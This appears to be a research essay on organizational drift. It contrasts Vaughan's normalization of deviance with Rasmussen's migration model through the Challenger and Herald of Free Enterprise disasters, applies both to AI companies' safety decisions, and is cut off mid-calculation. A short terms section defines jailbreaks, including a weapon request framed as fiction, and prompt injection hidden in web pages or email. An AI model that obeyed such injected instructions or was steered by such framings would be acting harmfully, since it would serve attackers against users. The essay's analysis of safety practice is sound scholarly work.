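# Normalization of deviance and gradient-driven migration: two explanations of organizational drift, tested on AI companies

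## The two accounts and what would tell them apart

Organizational drift occurs when an organization gradually loses safety margin without anyone deciding that it should. Investigators often find after an accident that the people running a plant or a fleet had moved a long way from their original precautions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes drift to the way people examine a surprising fault, explain it and accept it, until they consider it normal. The engineer Jens Rasmussen attributed it to constant pressure to save money and effort, which pushes ordinary work toward the limit of what is safe.

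Either explanation could account for an AI company releasing a model with a known weakness or before finishing its safety tests. The company may have come to see such releases as normal, or pressure may have pushed it into them. Outsiders see the same release in either case, but the remedy may depend on which explanation is right, since correcting a mistaken belief about a hazard is different from easing a deadline.

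Vaughan set out her account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* ten years earlier. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), which looks back on that research, describes a sequence that NASA's engineers and managers repeated launch after launch. They found an anomaly, meaning an observation that departs from what the design or the safety rules led people to expect, and treated it as a possible sign of danger. After analysis, they reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and it also became a precedent once the next mission came home safely. The accepted standard, the level of damage, risk or uncertainty that an organization tolerates at a given time, loosened in small steps, each defensible by comparison with the last. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. The deviance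 is visible mainly to outsiders. Inside NASA, the people who accepted the damage were following procedure, and they signed and filed a waiver when they made an exception to a rule.

Rasmussen was a systems engineer who spent decades studying industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. His 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, starts with ordinary work, in which people always have some freedom in how they do their jobs. Managers push steadily for lower cost, and staff find out for themselves which ways of working take less effort. People try many small variations and tend to keep the cheaper and easier ones. Practice as a whole therefore moves toward the safety boundary, the limit beyond which they lose control of the process or an accident can follow. This is gradient-driven migration, where the gradient is the slope down which practice tends to slide. It can happen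 without a surprising fault and without anyone approving it. Rasmussen read the court reports on several disasters, including the Bhopal chemical leak and the Chernobyl reactor explosion. He argued that pressure for cost-effectiveness had been moving the organizations toward an accident for some time, and that the disasters were therefore more than coincidences of separate errors.

### Rival predictions

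In their strictest form, the two accounts predict different things about what starts a change and what records it leaves. Neither author listed these differences, and both qualified their claims more than a table can show.

| | Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | Gradient-driven migration (Rasmussen) |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a change? | An anomaly that the organization has survived | A deadline, a budget cut or a rival's move |
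| What shape does it take? | Steps, one for each acceptance | Continuous movement |
| What trace does it leave? | Formal acceptances with reasons | Many small local savings, few of which anyone records as a safety decision |
| What happens if the pressure lifts? | The accepted standard stays loose | Movement slows |
| What happens if no anomaly appears? | Nothing moves | Movement continues |

The last row offers the clearest test. Vaughan's mechanism requires people to notice an anomaly and come to accept it, so it cannot explain a precaution that eroded without anyone noticing one. Rasmussen gave a reason to expect such cases. When a system has several layers of defence, a breach in one has no immediate visible effect, so people can keep cutting back on that layer without any warning. Similarly, when a company shortens a safety test, the parts it no longer runs cannot reveal anomalies.

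Timing is also good evidence if someone recorded the dates. If a standard loosens after an anomaly has passed without harm, that favours Vaughan's account, whereas loosening in the week of a rival's launch favours Rasmussen's. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study in which people played a simplified race to develop AI, gives some support to the idea that rivals' actions matter in this way. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

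The shape of the drift and the written trace it leaves are weaker guides for AI companies. Models come out as separate releases, so even continuous drift will look like a series of steps to anyone who sees only the releases. The amount of paperwork depends on an organization's habits. Vaughan found the words "acceptable risk" in NASA's risk assessments for components throughout the shuttle, because NASA required engineers to judge the remaining risks before each launch. Likewise, a company that publishes a safety report on each model will leave a record that looks like a reasoned acceptance of risk, even if it had already decided to release the model to meet a launch date.

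The prediction about lifting the pressure needs two qualifications. Production pressure comes from schedules, budgets and rivals, and pushes people to deliver sooner or more cheaply. A later deadline may relieve it without changing people's preference for less effort. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, a paper on research in hospitals, also observes that relieving the pressure may bring staff back to good practice, but that workarounds can become entrenched when the pressure is severe and prolonged. A practice that continues after the pressure lifts may therefore still have begun because of it.

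### Where the accounts overlap

Production pressure is part of Vaughan's theory. She called the process by which NASA's staff came to accept more and more damage the "production of culture". She explained it by a "culture of production", an outlook shared by engineers and managers in which trading safety against cost and schedule was a normal part of the job. She used a third factor, "structural secrecy", to explain why nobody stepped in. Division of labour and reporting lines kept people from seeing the whole danger, although nobody was hiding it. Vaughan held that none of these factors would have been enough alone.

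Later writers broadened the concept. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes deviations that become established through a mix of production pressures, poor communication and workplace culture. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept to AI companies and puts production pressure first among its four mechanisms. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper on patient safety, treats normalization and organizational drift as a single topic. Broadening the concept does no harm if the aim is to warn people, but the broader version fits any organization that became less safe under pressure, so no case could favor Rasmussen's account over it.

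Rasmussen's account also includes belief. In his diagram, people act on a *perceived* boundary of acceptable performance, which may lie some distance from the real one. Where they perceive it depends partly on counterpressure, meaning any force that pushes practice away from the safety boundary, such as a safety campaign or an inspector. He also pointed out that one department's real limit depends on what other departments have done to their own defences, and that people absorbed in daily work will find this hard to see, which is close to the idea of structural secrecy.

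The physician Richard Cook later worked with Rasmussen on a model that combines the two accounts. In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) assumed that an organization keeps its own limit somewhere short of the true boundary, and that staff who notice they have crossed it hurry back. Pressure keeps pushing practice against this limit. If staff cross it without an accident, the limit may creep outward, and a painful, well-publicized accident usually moves it back in one step. In *Going Solid and Flirting With the Margin*, a talk to the heads of air navigation services, Cook (2015) used Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" for the outward creep. On this reading, normalization changes the standard by which people judge the practices that pressure has shifted.

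One of their hospital cases shows how hard it can be to tell the two accounts apart. A surgical team put a patient under anaesthetic with no intensive-care bed free, because staff routinely started operations expecting a bed to open up. Then the patient due to leave intensive care got worse, and the team cancelled the operation. The bed shortage was the pressure, and starting without a free bed had become an accepted standard. If the staff had gone back to waiting for a bed once the shortage ended, pressure would have been the main cause. If they had kept starting early, the standard itself would have changed, and someone would have had to correct it separately.

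The two accounts can therefore be parts of one process, and the question in any particular case is which part explains the drift. Vaughan's *System Effects* compares *Challenger* with the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 and notes that NASA always stopped flights to repair faults that plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct. NASA put the schedule first only when a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to tolerate it. Since NASA faced the same schedule pressure with both kinds of fault, that pressure cannot explain the difference by itself, and the explanation must also include how engineers interpreted the faults.

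The years between the two accidents are harder to classify. NASA's funding and safety staff grew after 1986 and then shrank again. According to Vaughan, successful missions revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle, which made the cuts easier to justify. In that period, acceptance seems to have made it easier for pressure to take effect, a combination that neither column of the table covers.

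### Two other explanations

A decision that looks unsafe may come from deliberate acceptance of a known risk rather than from drift. The people in charge may have thought the benefits outweighed the risk, and every case needs checking for this possibility. Vaughan began her research with a version of this explanation in which "amorally calculating managers" broke rules to keep to a schedule. She dropped it in the thirteenth month, when she discovered that the actions she had thought were violations complied with NASA's rules.

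Deliberate acceptance can also be respectable. A company may tell its customers about a weakness, explain why it is releasing the model anyway and keep treating the weakness as a defect to fix. The danger looks as large to the company after the decision as before, whereas under normalization it comes to look smaller or stops looking like a danger. Migration differs from deliberate acceptance because it involves many decisions about cost and convenience but none about the overall risk. The AI race experiment is awkward evidence because players who fell behind may have understood the danger and judged it worth running. Its conclusion is that competition can raise the strategic value of taking a risk, apart from any tendency to underestimate it.

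Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who argued hardest against the *Challenger* launch, objected to the move away from individual choice when he read Vaughan's draft: "You make us sound like puppets." None of the others who read the draft contested her interpretation. His objection is still a useful caution for other cases, where the records may show that a particular person saw the danger clearly and overrode a warning.

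The other alternative is reasonable learning from experience. Early safety limits are often guesses, and it is right to relax one when good evidence shows it was too strict. Rasmussen allowed for this, arguing that working close to a known boundary may be safer than insisting on a wide margin that pressure will later erode unpredictably. From outside, learning and normalization can look much the same, because in both an organization examines a surprise, explains it and loosens the standard.

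They differ in the quality of the evidence. A run of successes reveals little about the risk of a rare disaster. The *Challenger* disaster followed 24 launches without a failure. Even if every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed about 38 percent of the time (0.96 to the power of 24 is roughly 0.38). Cook and Rasmussen pointed out that only accidents show unambiguously where the boundary lies. Short of an accident, the best evidence comes from work that could have proved the organization wrong, such as an experiment to find the cause of an anomaly or a test under harsher conditions than the system has already survived. A standard that has loosened over time but never tightened in response to a finding is probably not based on the evidence.

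### Terms for the AI cases

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. It reports a model's safety tests and their results in a document called a system card. Its safety framework is a published policy on what safeguards different dangerous capabilities require.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a request for weapon-making instructions presented as fiction. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them, usually against the user's interest.

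Neither weakness has a complete fix. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that prompt-injection attacks were succeeding less often over time. It also described how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the harm is limited if one fails. Rasmussen expected defences to wear away unnoticed in layered designs of this kind. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the following edition, reported that technical safeguards were improving but attackers could still get around them. These companies therefore usually release systems with some known weakness. An explanation of drift has to account for the rate of failure that a company tolerates and how it arrived at that rate.

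The word "deviance" is hard to apply to AI companies because, as Barkett and colleagues note, an emerging technology has no mature standard to measure against, so industry practice becomes the baseline. A company that does what its rivals do may then see no deviation, even if all of them have become less careful. The firmest standard is often the company's own earlier promises, in its safety framework or in the system cards for its previous models.

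## Challenger: how O-ring damage came to be accepted

When NASA set its standard for the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, its engineers did not expect hot gas to reach the seals. By 1985, NASA and its contractor were treating burned seals as an ordinary result of flying. On 28 January 1986, the seals in one joint failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

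Most of what outsiders know about the years before the accident comes from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). William Rogers, a former secretary of state, led the inquiry. Vaughan drew on the same documents for her book.

### The joint and its backup

Each booster was a steel tube full of solid fuel. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the tube in sections, and workers joined them at the launch site. At each of these "field joints", the rim of one section slotted into a groove in the next, and two thin rubber rings, the O-rings, closed the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. When the motor ignited, the rising pressure was meant to push the primary O-ring into the gap and seal it. If that ring failed, the secondary O-ring behind it would take over. The joint at the nozzle also had a primary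 and a secondary ring.

NASA chose Thiokol to build the boosters because of cost. Its evaluators placed Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, but Thiokol's motors were expected to cost the least per flight. The selection officials considered the company's technical weaknesses easy to correct.

In a 1977 test, engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. They expected the metal to squeeze the rings more tightly, but the two sides of the joint bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this "joint rotation" would cause serious trouble, and they scheduled no tests to find out. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project for NASA, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also objected to the joint in two memos,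 in 1978 and 1979, the first of which warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

In 1980 NASA listed the joint as having a backup, a second O-ring, although according to the same entry nobody could verify that the backup worked once the motor passed 40 percent of its maximum pressure. In December 1982 Marshall's managers reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so a headquarters official signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. Two NASA officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection. Many managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases, and in 1985 they were citing it as a reason to fly.

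### Vaughan's five steps

O-ring damage first occurred on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring in a field joint. Thiokol studied the damage and blamed holes in the putty for letting the gas through as a narrow jet. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level review for the next flight or entered it in Marshall's system for tracking problems.

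The handling of O-ring damage became more formal after the tenth flight, in February 1984 (flights are numbered here in order of launch). Vaughan's book divides the cycle of acceptance into five steps, two of which are official acts, one acknowledging the risk and the other accepting it. The Commission's documents show three clear rounds of this cycle.

| Step | After flight 10 (February 1984) | After flight 15 (January 1985) | After flight 17 (April 1985) |
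|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Erosion of primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Soot beyond the primary rings, and heat damage to a secondary ring, at 53°F | A nozzle's primary ring that never sealed, and erosion of the secondary ring |
| Acknowledgement | Thiokol filed a problem report | Marshall's booster manager ordered a recap of all erosion | The same manager imposed a "launch constraint" |
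| Review | Analysts put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches; a test ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing | Thiokol named cold as a factor and warned that the next flight could see the same | Engineers blamed a weakness in the leak check for that joint |
| Acceptance | NASA headquarters agreed to fly with "some O-ring erosion" possible | Headquarters saw a chart calling it an "acceptable risk" | The manager waived the constraint for each flight |
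| Launch | Flight 11, April 1984 | Flight 16, April 1985 | Flight 19, July 1985 |

The people who prepared the 1985 chart for headquarters justified their verdict by citing the review for flight 11. They were therefore comparing the new damage with what NASA had accepted a year earlier, rather than with the original expectation of no damage. The comparison was also poor because most earlier damage had come from gas jets striking a ring that had already sealed the gap. On flight 15, gas got past primary rings before they sealed. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that a ring loses material much faster in that condition, which he described as a race between erosion and sealing.

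Analysts had calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and more recently 0.070, but a nozzle-joint ring on Flight 17 lost 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which formally required staff to resolve or explain the problem before the next flight. He then waived it six times in a row. His explanation was that the leak check on this nozzle had used too little air pressure, so the putty could hide a ring that was unable to seal. Later nozzles would be checked at 200 pounds per square inch. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect too.

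The stronger leak check also blew more holes in the putty, because it used air at higher pressure. In the first nine flights, with weaker checks, inspectors found one damaged field joint. After the pressure for the field-joint check was raised to 200 pounds, more than half of the missions had leakage or erosion in a field joint. For the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent as the pressure increased. Thiokol and NASA knew about this effect and accepted it because the stronger check let them confirm that a ring could seal.

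Vaughan's cycle fits these years better than it fits 1977 to 1982. The dispute in that earlier period was about laboratory results rather than damage that a flight had survived, and the first erosion did not go through the formal reviews.

### A standard that loosens by chance

Judging each result against the damage already accepted can loosen a standard even if the hardware gets no worse. In an invented example, an organization tolerates any damage up to the worst it has survived, and learns of the damage only after landing. Three flights suffer damage of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.08 inches. The tolerance is 0.05 inches after the first flight and stays there after the second, because lighter damage does not lower it. After the third it rises to 0.08 inches, a 60 percent increase, although nobody has pushed for a looser standard.

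If damage varies at random around a constant average, the chance that a given flight sets a new record is one divided by the number of flights so far. Over 24 flights, the tolerance would loosen an average of about 2.8 times after the first flight (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/24), and it would never tighten.

NASA's reviewers were less crude than this, since they also relied on calculations and on tests of rings with pieces cut out. No ring recovered from a field joint ever had erosion deeper than the 0.053 inches found after the second flight. But the range of damage they tolerated grew, from erosion of a ring that had sealed, to leakage past a ring that had not, and finally to the complete failure of a primary ring. When a commissioner suggested that, in this last case, NASA had raised its limits as the damage got worse, Mulloy agreed.

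The physicist Richard Feynman attacked another argument for flying in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only one-third of the ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. Feynman replied that erosion "was a clue that something was wrong". He explained that engineers use a safety factor to allow for unexpected loads or flaws, and that the structure should come through its expected load undamaged. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under ordinary traffic, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

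He also examined the formula used to predict maximum erosion. Analysts had fitted it to scattered data, and some of the points lay at twice the predicted value. Erosion of twice the forecast was therefore quite possible even if the rest of the model was right.

Feynman found the same loosening of standards for the shuttle's main engines, which he thought were generally well engineered. The original rule allowed a part to run for half as long as two samples had run without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set their limit at 1,375 seconds, the time at which a crack had appeared. Officials then defended the rule by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure. Here NASA also had a practical reason to loosen the rule, because *Challenger* was due to fly with an engine that would come very close to the limit.

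### Culture, schedule and secrecy

Vaughan's three elements explain why competent people kept repeating the cycle. The work-group culture developed among engineers at NASA and Thiokol who examined the boosters together after each flight. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, describes how they routinely disagreed and used numbers to settle their disagreements. They often made a fix after finding damage, and as the shuttles kept coming home, they came to share a belief that the joint was safe enough. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an aviation consultancy's summary of her research, quotes her description of this as "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The belief spread well beyond the group. The official who signed the 1983 waiver told the Rogers Commission that people had considered the boosters among the least worrying parts of the shuttle.

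The culture of production goes back to the bargain that got the shuttle approved. NASA's leaders persuaded Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by carrying cargo for customers. In an interview with the documentary producer Retro Report, Vaughan recalled early predictions of 60 launches a year. NASA never managed more than nine in a year. The budget assumed a launch rate the shuttle could not reach, so NASA was always behind schedule. According to Vaughan, the obstacle to a redesign was time rather than money for new hardware, and delay was unacceptable unless the data clearly showed a serious threat to safety.

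Structural secrecy kept people outside the work group from correcting the group. Thiokol's analysis after flight 15 was 18 pages long at a middle level of review. By the time it reached headquarters, it was one page and did not mention temperature. The senior officials responsible for launching *Challenger* did not know of a launch constraint. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known of it either, although company letters cited the report that contained it. NASA's chief engineer told the Rogers Commission that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup.

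This secrecy was only partial. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol managers gave headquarters a detailed briefing that listed every case of erosion. They called the lack of a good second seal in the field joint "most critical", but advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. Headquarters therefore had the facts by then, and it accepted the managers' view that flying was safe.

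### The night before the launch

By late 1985 some Thiokol engineers no longer shared the group's confidence. In a July memo, Boisjoly warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had. The company set up a task force, but one manager, Robert Ebeling, opened his October report on it with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. Bench tests had also given engineers reason to worry about cold. When they let the metal pull away from a ring, as it did at ignition, the ring kept contact at 100°F. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

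On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted an overnight low near 20°F. In a teleconference that evening, which the Rogers Commission reconstructed from testimony, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the O-ring temperature on flight 15 and the lowest in their experience. NASA's side asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone pointed out that flight 22 had leaked soot at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

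Thiokol's team left the teleconference to confer for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of launching. The senior manager present, Jerry Mason, asked the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation. Lund testified that contractors normally had to prove a flight was safe, but that night Thiokol had tried to prove it was unsafe and failed.

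The managers also looked at only part of the evidence. They compared the temperatures of the flights that had suffered damage and saw no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, a comparison that needed no new tests but that nobody had made. All four launches with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the case, since investigators chose the dividing line after seeing the data. The joint that failed on Challenger was at about 31°F at launch.

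### Disagreement over the cause

The Commission blamed poor communication and managers' judgment. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to act or to tell their superiors. The Commission also gave a whole chapter to "Pressures on the System", in which it argued that the planned launch rate was more than NASA's staff and supplies could sustain.

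The engineers who opposed the launch put more weight on what managers did that night. Boisjoly testified that he felt management was "under a lot of pressure to launch". Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval. He told Retro Report that NASA had pressed the company to change its mind and that the company "gave them what they wanted to hear". But Mason told investigators that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking.

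In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow complained that Vaughan had emphasized culture when she should have emphasized power. On his reading, managers with a schedule to keep used their authority over the engineers. An account based on shared beliefs can make such a decision look like one that everyone drifted into together.

Vaughan argues that the managers did not knowingly gamble. Feynman had compared the repeated acceptance of erosion to Russian roulette. Aerossurance quotes her reply that nobody was playing it, because analysis and successful missions had convinced engineers and managers that flying was safe. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan argues more generally against assuming that organizations break rules after weighing the penalties. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public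 bodies, only two of which showed evidence of such careful weighing. The review is a reason to doubt the assumption, but it cannot show what Thiokol's managers were thinking.

Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan on the years before the launch. He told the Rogers Commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, which he defined as conditions within past experience. Although he fought hardest against the launch, he had earlier accepted a good deal of erosion himself. Perrow's reading is stronger for the final evening, when the engineers had changed their minds but the managers had not, and the managers prevailed because of their rank. The Rogers Commission also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, so no one on the call had the job of defending safety against the schedule.

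The dates also fit Vaughan's account better than a purely Rasmussen-style one, since each major loosening in 1984 and 1985 came after NASA had survived an anomaly. Pressure better explains two episodes. The first is the waiver of March 1983, just before a launch. The second came in December 1985, when Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months, in order to shorten the list. The engineer Brian Russell drafted the request to close the erosion problem, though there was no new finding about the joint and the work of fixing it had barely begun. Asked why by the Rogers Commission, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but staff recorded the problem as closed five days before the launch, so the constraint never came up in the final review.

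In 1988 the organizational researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken offered an explanation, which they called fine-tuning, that lies between the two accounts. Success makes managers more confident, so they come to regard part of the safety margin as waste and keep trimming it until something breaks. Unlike Vaughan's process, fine-tuning does not need an anomaly. It also gives past success a larger role than Rasmussen did, since success persuades people that the savings are safe. Fine-tuning describes deliberate savings well, but much of the O-ring history involved unplanned damage. NASA found the rings burned and then had to decide whether to stop flying.

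### The idea in other industries

Researchers have since applied Vaughan's concept outside NASA. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases and found 33 papers on safety in high-risk industries, including healthcare, oil and gas, aviation and rail. They left out papers that dealt only with the shuttle disasters and drew seven recurring themes from the rest: people getting used to risk, production pressure, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of bad consequences, and the quality of the response to early warnings.

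The themes appeared in every main sector, but unevenly. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but only three discussed people getting used to risk. In energy and process plants, eight of nine papers did. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that healthcare's habit of blaming individuals may keep such behaviour hidden there. The difference could equally come from what researchers chose to write about.

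Many of the examples also differ from Vaughan's original case. Clinicians disconnect monitors early to free an operating room, and train drivers grow used to running past caution signals. People take these shortcuts under pressure, often without the formal review that NASA gave the burned O-rings. The reviewers note that the process they describe parallels Rasmussen's migration.

The review cannot establish that normalization causes accidents. By its own count, 21 of the studies relied on secondary data and seven of the remaining 13 were case studies (the two groups add up to 34, one more than the review's total). Many of the papers start from an accident and work backwards, so they contain little about organizations that tolerated similar deviations without harm. The search terms also favoured authors who had already adopted the concept. Only one person coded the texts, and the reviewers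 did not grade the studies for quality. They describe their model of how the themes interact as preliminary and untested, and they call for experiments. Experiments on near misses can test whether surviving one deviation makes people readier to accept the next, because they can compare people who had that experience with people who did not.

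## The Herald of Free Enterprise: how cost and effort pressure wears down defences

NASA's engineers saw that the O-rings were burned and had to decide what the damage meant. Rasmussen was more interested in precautions that wear away without anyone facing such a decision. One of his main examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open.

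The ship sailed in calm weather with about 460 passengers and 80 crew. When it cleared the outer breakwater and gathered speed, the bow wave poured through the doorway onto the vehicle deck. The water ran to one side, and within about four minutes the ferry had rolled over in the shallows. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), the British government's summary of the accident, lists 193 deaths. The official inquiry had confirmed 188 by September 1987.

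Barry Sheen, the judge who led the inquiry, found that the assistant boatswain, who should have closed the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The boatswain was the last man on the vehicle deck, but he did not regard closing the doors as his job. The officer in charge of loading had to make sure the doors were secure, but company instructions also required him to be on the bridge before departure. Officers had come to interpret the duty to secure the doors as checking that someone was at the controls or on his way there. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Nobody had reported a problem, so the company's standing orders allowed him to assume that the ship was ready.

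Sheen blamed the company as well as the crew. The owner, Townsend Car Ferries, had ordered the ship for the short crossing between Dover and Calais, where vehicles could drive onto both decks at once. Zeebrugge's ramp had a single level, and at some tides it could not reach the upper deck unless the crew filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. The ship then sailed before the pumps had emptied the tanks, which left the doorway closer to the water. The company had turned down a faster pump as too expensive, at about £25,000. It also used one fewer deck officer on the Zeebrugge run than on the Calais run, because the longer crossing gave officers more time to rest. In 1986 the operations manager at Zeebrugge wrote to colleagues that ships should leave 15 minutes early, and urged them to pressure officers who loaded too slowly.

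### Six sets of decisions

Rasmussen drew the causes of the capsize as a tree, with branches for six parts of the business.

| Part of the business | Choices in the tree | How they added to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel design | Stability analysis; equipment added at the shipyard | Less stability in reserve |
| Harbour design | Different berths at Calais and Zeebrugge | A different docking procedure |
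| Cargo management | Truck companies' habit of overloading | A heavier ship |
| Passenger management | Excess numbers on board | A heavier ship |
| Traffic scheduling | The ship's transfer to Zeebrugge; standing orders; time pressure | Less time for checks |
| Vessel operation | The captain's planning; crew working patterns; unsafe rules of thumb | Departure without confirmation that the doors were shut |

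Most of these choices made sense to the person making them. Sailing early protected the timetable, a smaller crew cost less, and the harbour's designers had no reason to think about how a ferry company would divide its officers' duties. But each choice used up safety margin that people elsewhere were counting on. For example, an officer could leave the doors to someone else without much risk as long as that person was awake, and a low bow was tolerable as long as the doors were shut.

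Rasmussen argued that the last mistake in such a sequence explains little, because many people doing their normal work had already created the conditions for the accident, and an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour then triggered it. He thought that if an extra precaution had blocked that mistake, something else would very probably have triggered the accident at another time.

The tree shows what was wrong with the company better than it shows what sank the ship that evening. Captains had complained about excess passengers on the company's ferries, but on 6 March the *Herald* carried well under half the passengers it could hold. Overcrowding belongs in the tree because it was a sign of how the company worked and could have endangered another voyage.

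The case also partly resembles Vaughan's account. Ships of the same company had sailed with their doors open at least five times before without a disaster. In 1985 a captain asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. One manager replied by asking whether the crew needed an indicator to tell them that the man responsible was "awake and sober". After the capsize the company fitted such lights to the sister ships within days. Its managers had therefore known of an anomaly that had passed without disaster several times, and had declined a cheap correction. But unlike NASA with the O-rings, they did not analyse the earlier sailings, explain why an open door might be tolerable or record a new limit. Their replies read more like impatience with an expense they thought unnecessary. Cost and convenience explain most of what happened at Zeebrugge, although the harmless earlier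 sailings probably made the expense easier to dismiss.

### Building Rasmussen's model

The model begins with the freedom that any job leaves to the people doing it. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, explain that planners usually write rules for one task at a time and cannot foresee every local circumstance, whereas workers have several tasks under way at once. Staff therefore have to adapt their instructions, even in nuclear power stations, and civil servants can deliberately disrupt an office by following every rule exactly. The *Herald*'s loading officer faced a simple form of this problem because two instructions required him to be in different places at the same time.

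Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing the work as an area with three edges. At one, the organization spends so much that it fails economically. At another, the workload becomes more than people can bear. The third is the safety boundary.

Managers' push for lower cost (the cost gradient) moves practice away from economic failure, and workers' preference for less effort (the effort gradient) moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Neither pushes practice away from the safety boundary, so together they push it toward that boundary.

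Staff numbers, weather and workload change from day to day, and people vary their methods to cope. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian movement, the random motion of molecules in a gas. Over time the variations add up to a drift in one direction, because people tend to keep the ones that save time or effort.

Rasmussen used the term "error margin" for the distance between the perceived boundary and the real one. Counterpressure such as a safety campaign can widen this margin, but he warned that a campaign works only while it continues, because the pressure it offsets never stops.

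Outside bodies that should resist cost pressure can weaken too. Rasmussen mapped the relations between institutions involved in several tanker and ferry accidents and concluded that competition during the 1980s shipping slump had neutralized both insurers and national authorities. Shipowners also had influence over the classification societies, which certify whether ships meet technical standards. An inspector who depends on the inspected company for business feels some of the same cost pressure.

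Later writers often draw an organization's state as a single dot moving across the diagram. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a blog post on the model, notes that Rasmussen was describing people who work within a system, and that he wrote of a "work space" rather than a "state space". At Zeebrugge, the port's managers, the loading officers and the truck companies each moved in their own work space, and nobody could track them all as one dot approaching one boundary.

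### Why layered defences decay unseen

When a system has several layers of defence, people can give one up without seeing any effect. For example, a hypothetical ferry line might have three independent checks on its doors, each of which fails on one sailing in 100. All three fail together on one sailing in a million, so with 2,000 sailings a year, the line can expect to leave port with its doors open about once in 500 years. If crews stop making one of the checks, the chance of an open-door sailing rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, yet the line still has an 82 percent chance of getting through a year without one (0.9999 to the power of 2,000). In such a year, its managers would see that the crews had saved time and that nothing had gone wrong. If crews dropped a second check, doors would be open on about 20 sailings a year and the problem would be obvious, but by then only one defence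 would be left.

The arithmetic assumes that the checks are independent, which is optimistic because a rushed departure can weaken all of them at once. On the *Herald*, every safeguard after the assistant boatswain depended on somebody having the time to look or feeling responsible for looking.

### How long drift takes

A second illustration, also with invented numbers, shows how pressure and counterpressure combine. An organization starts 10 units from the safety boundary. Pressure moves its practice 0.3 units a month toward the boundary, and counterpressure moves it back by 0.1. The mean time to the boundary is the margin divided by the net speed:

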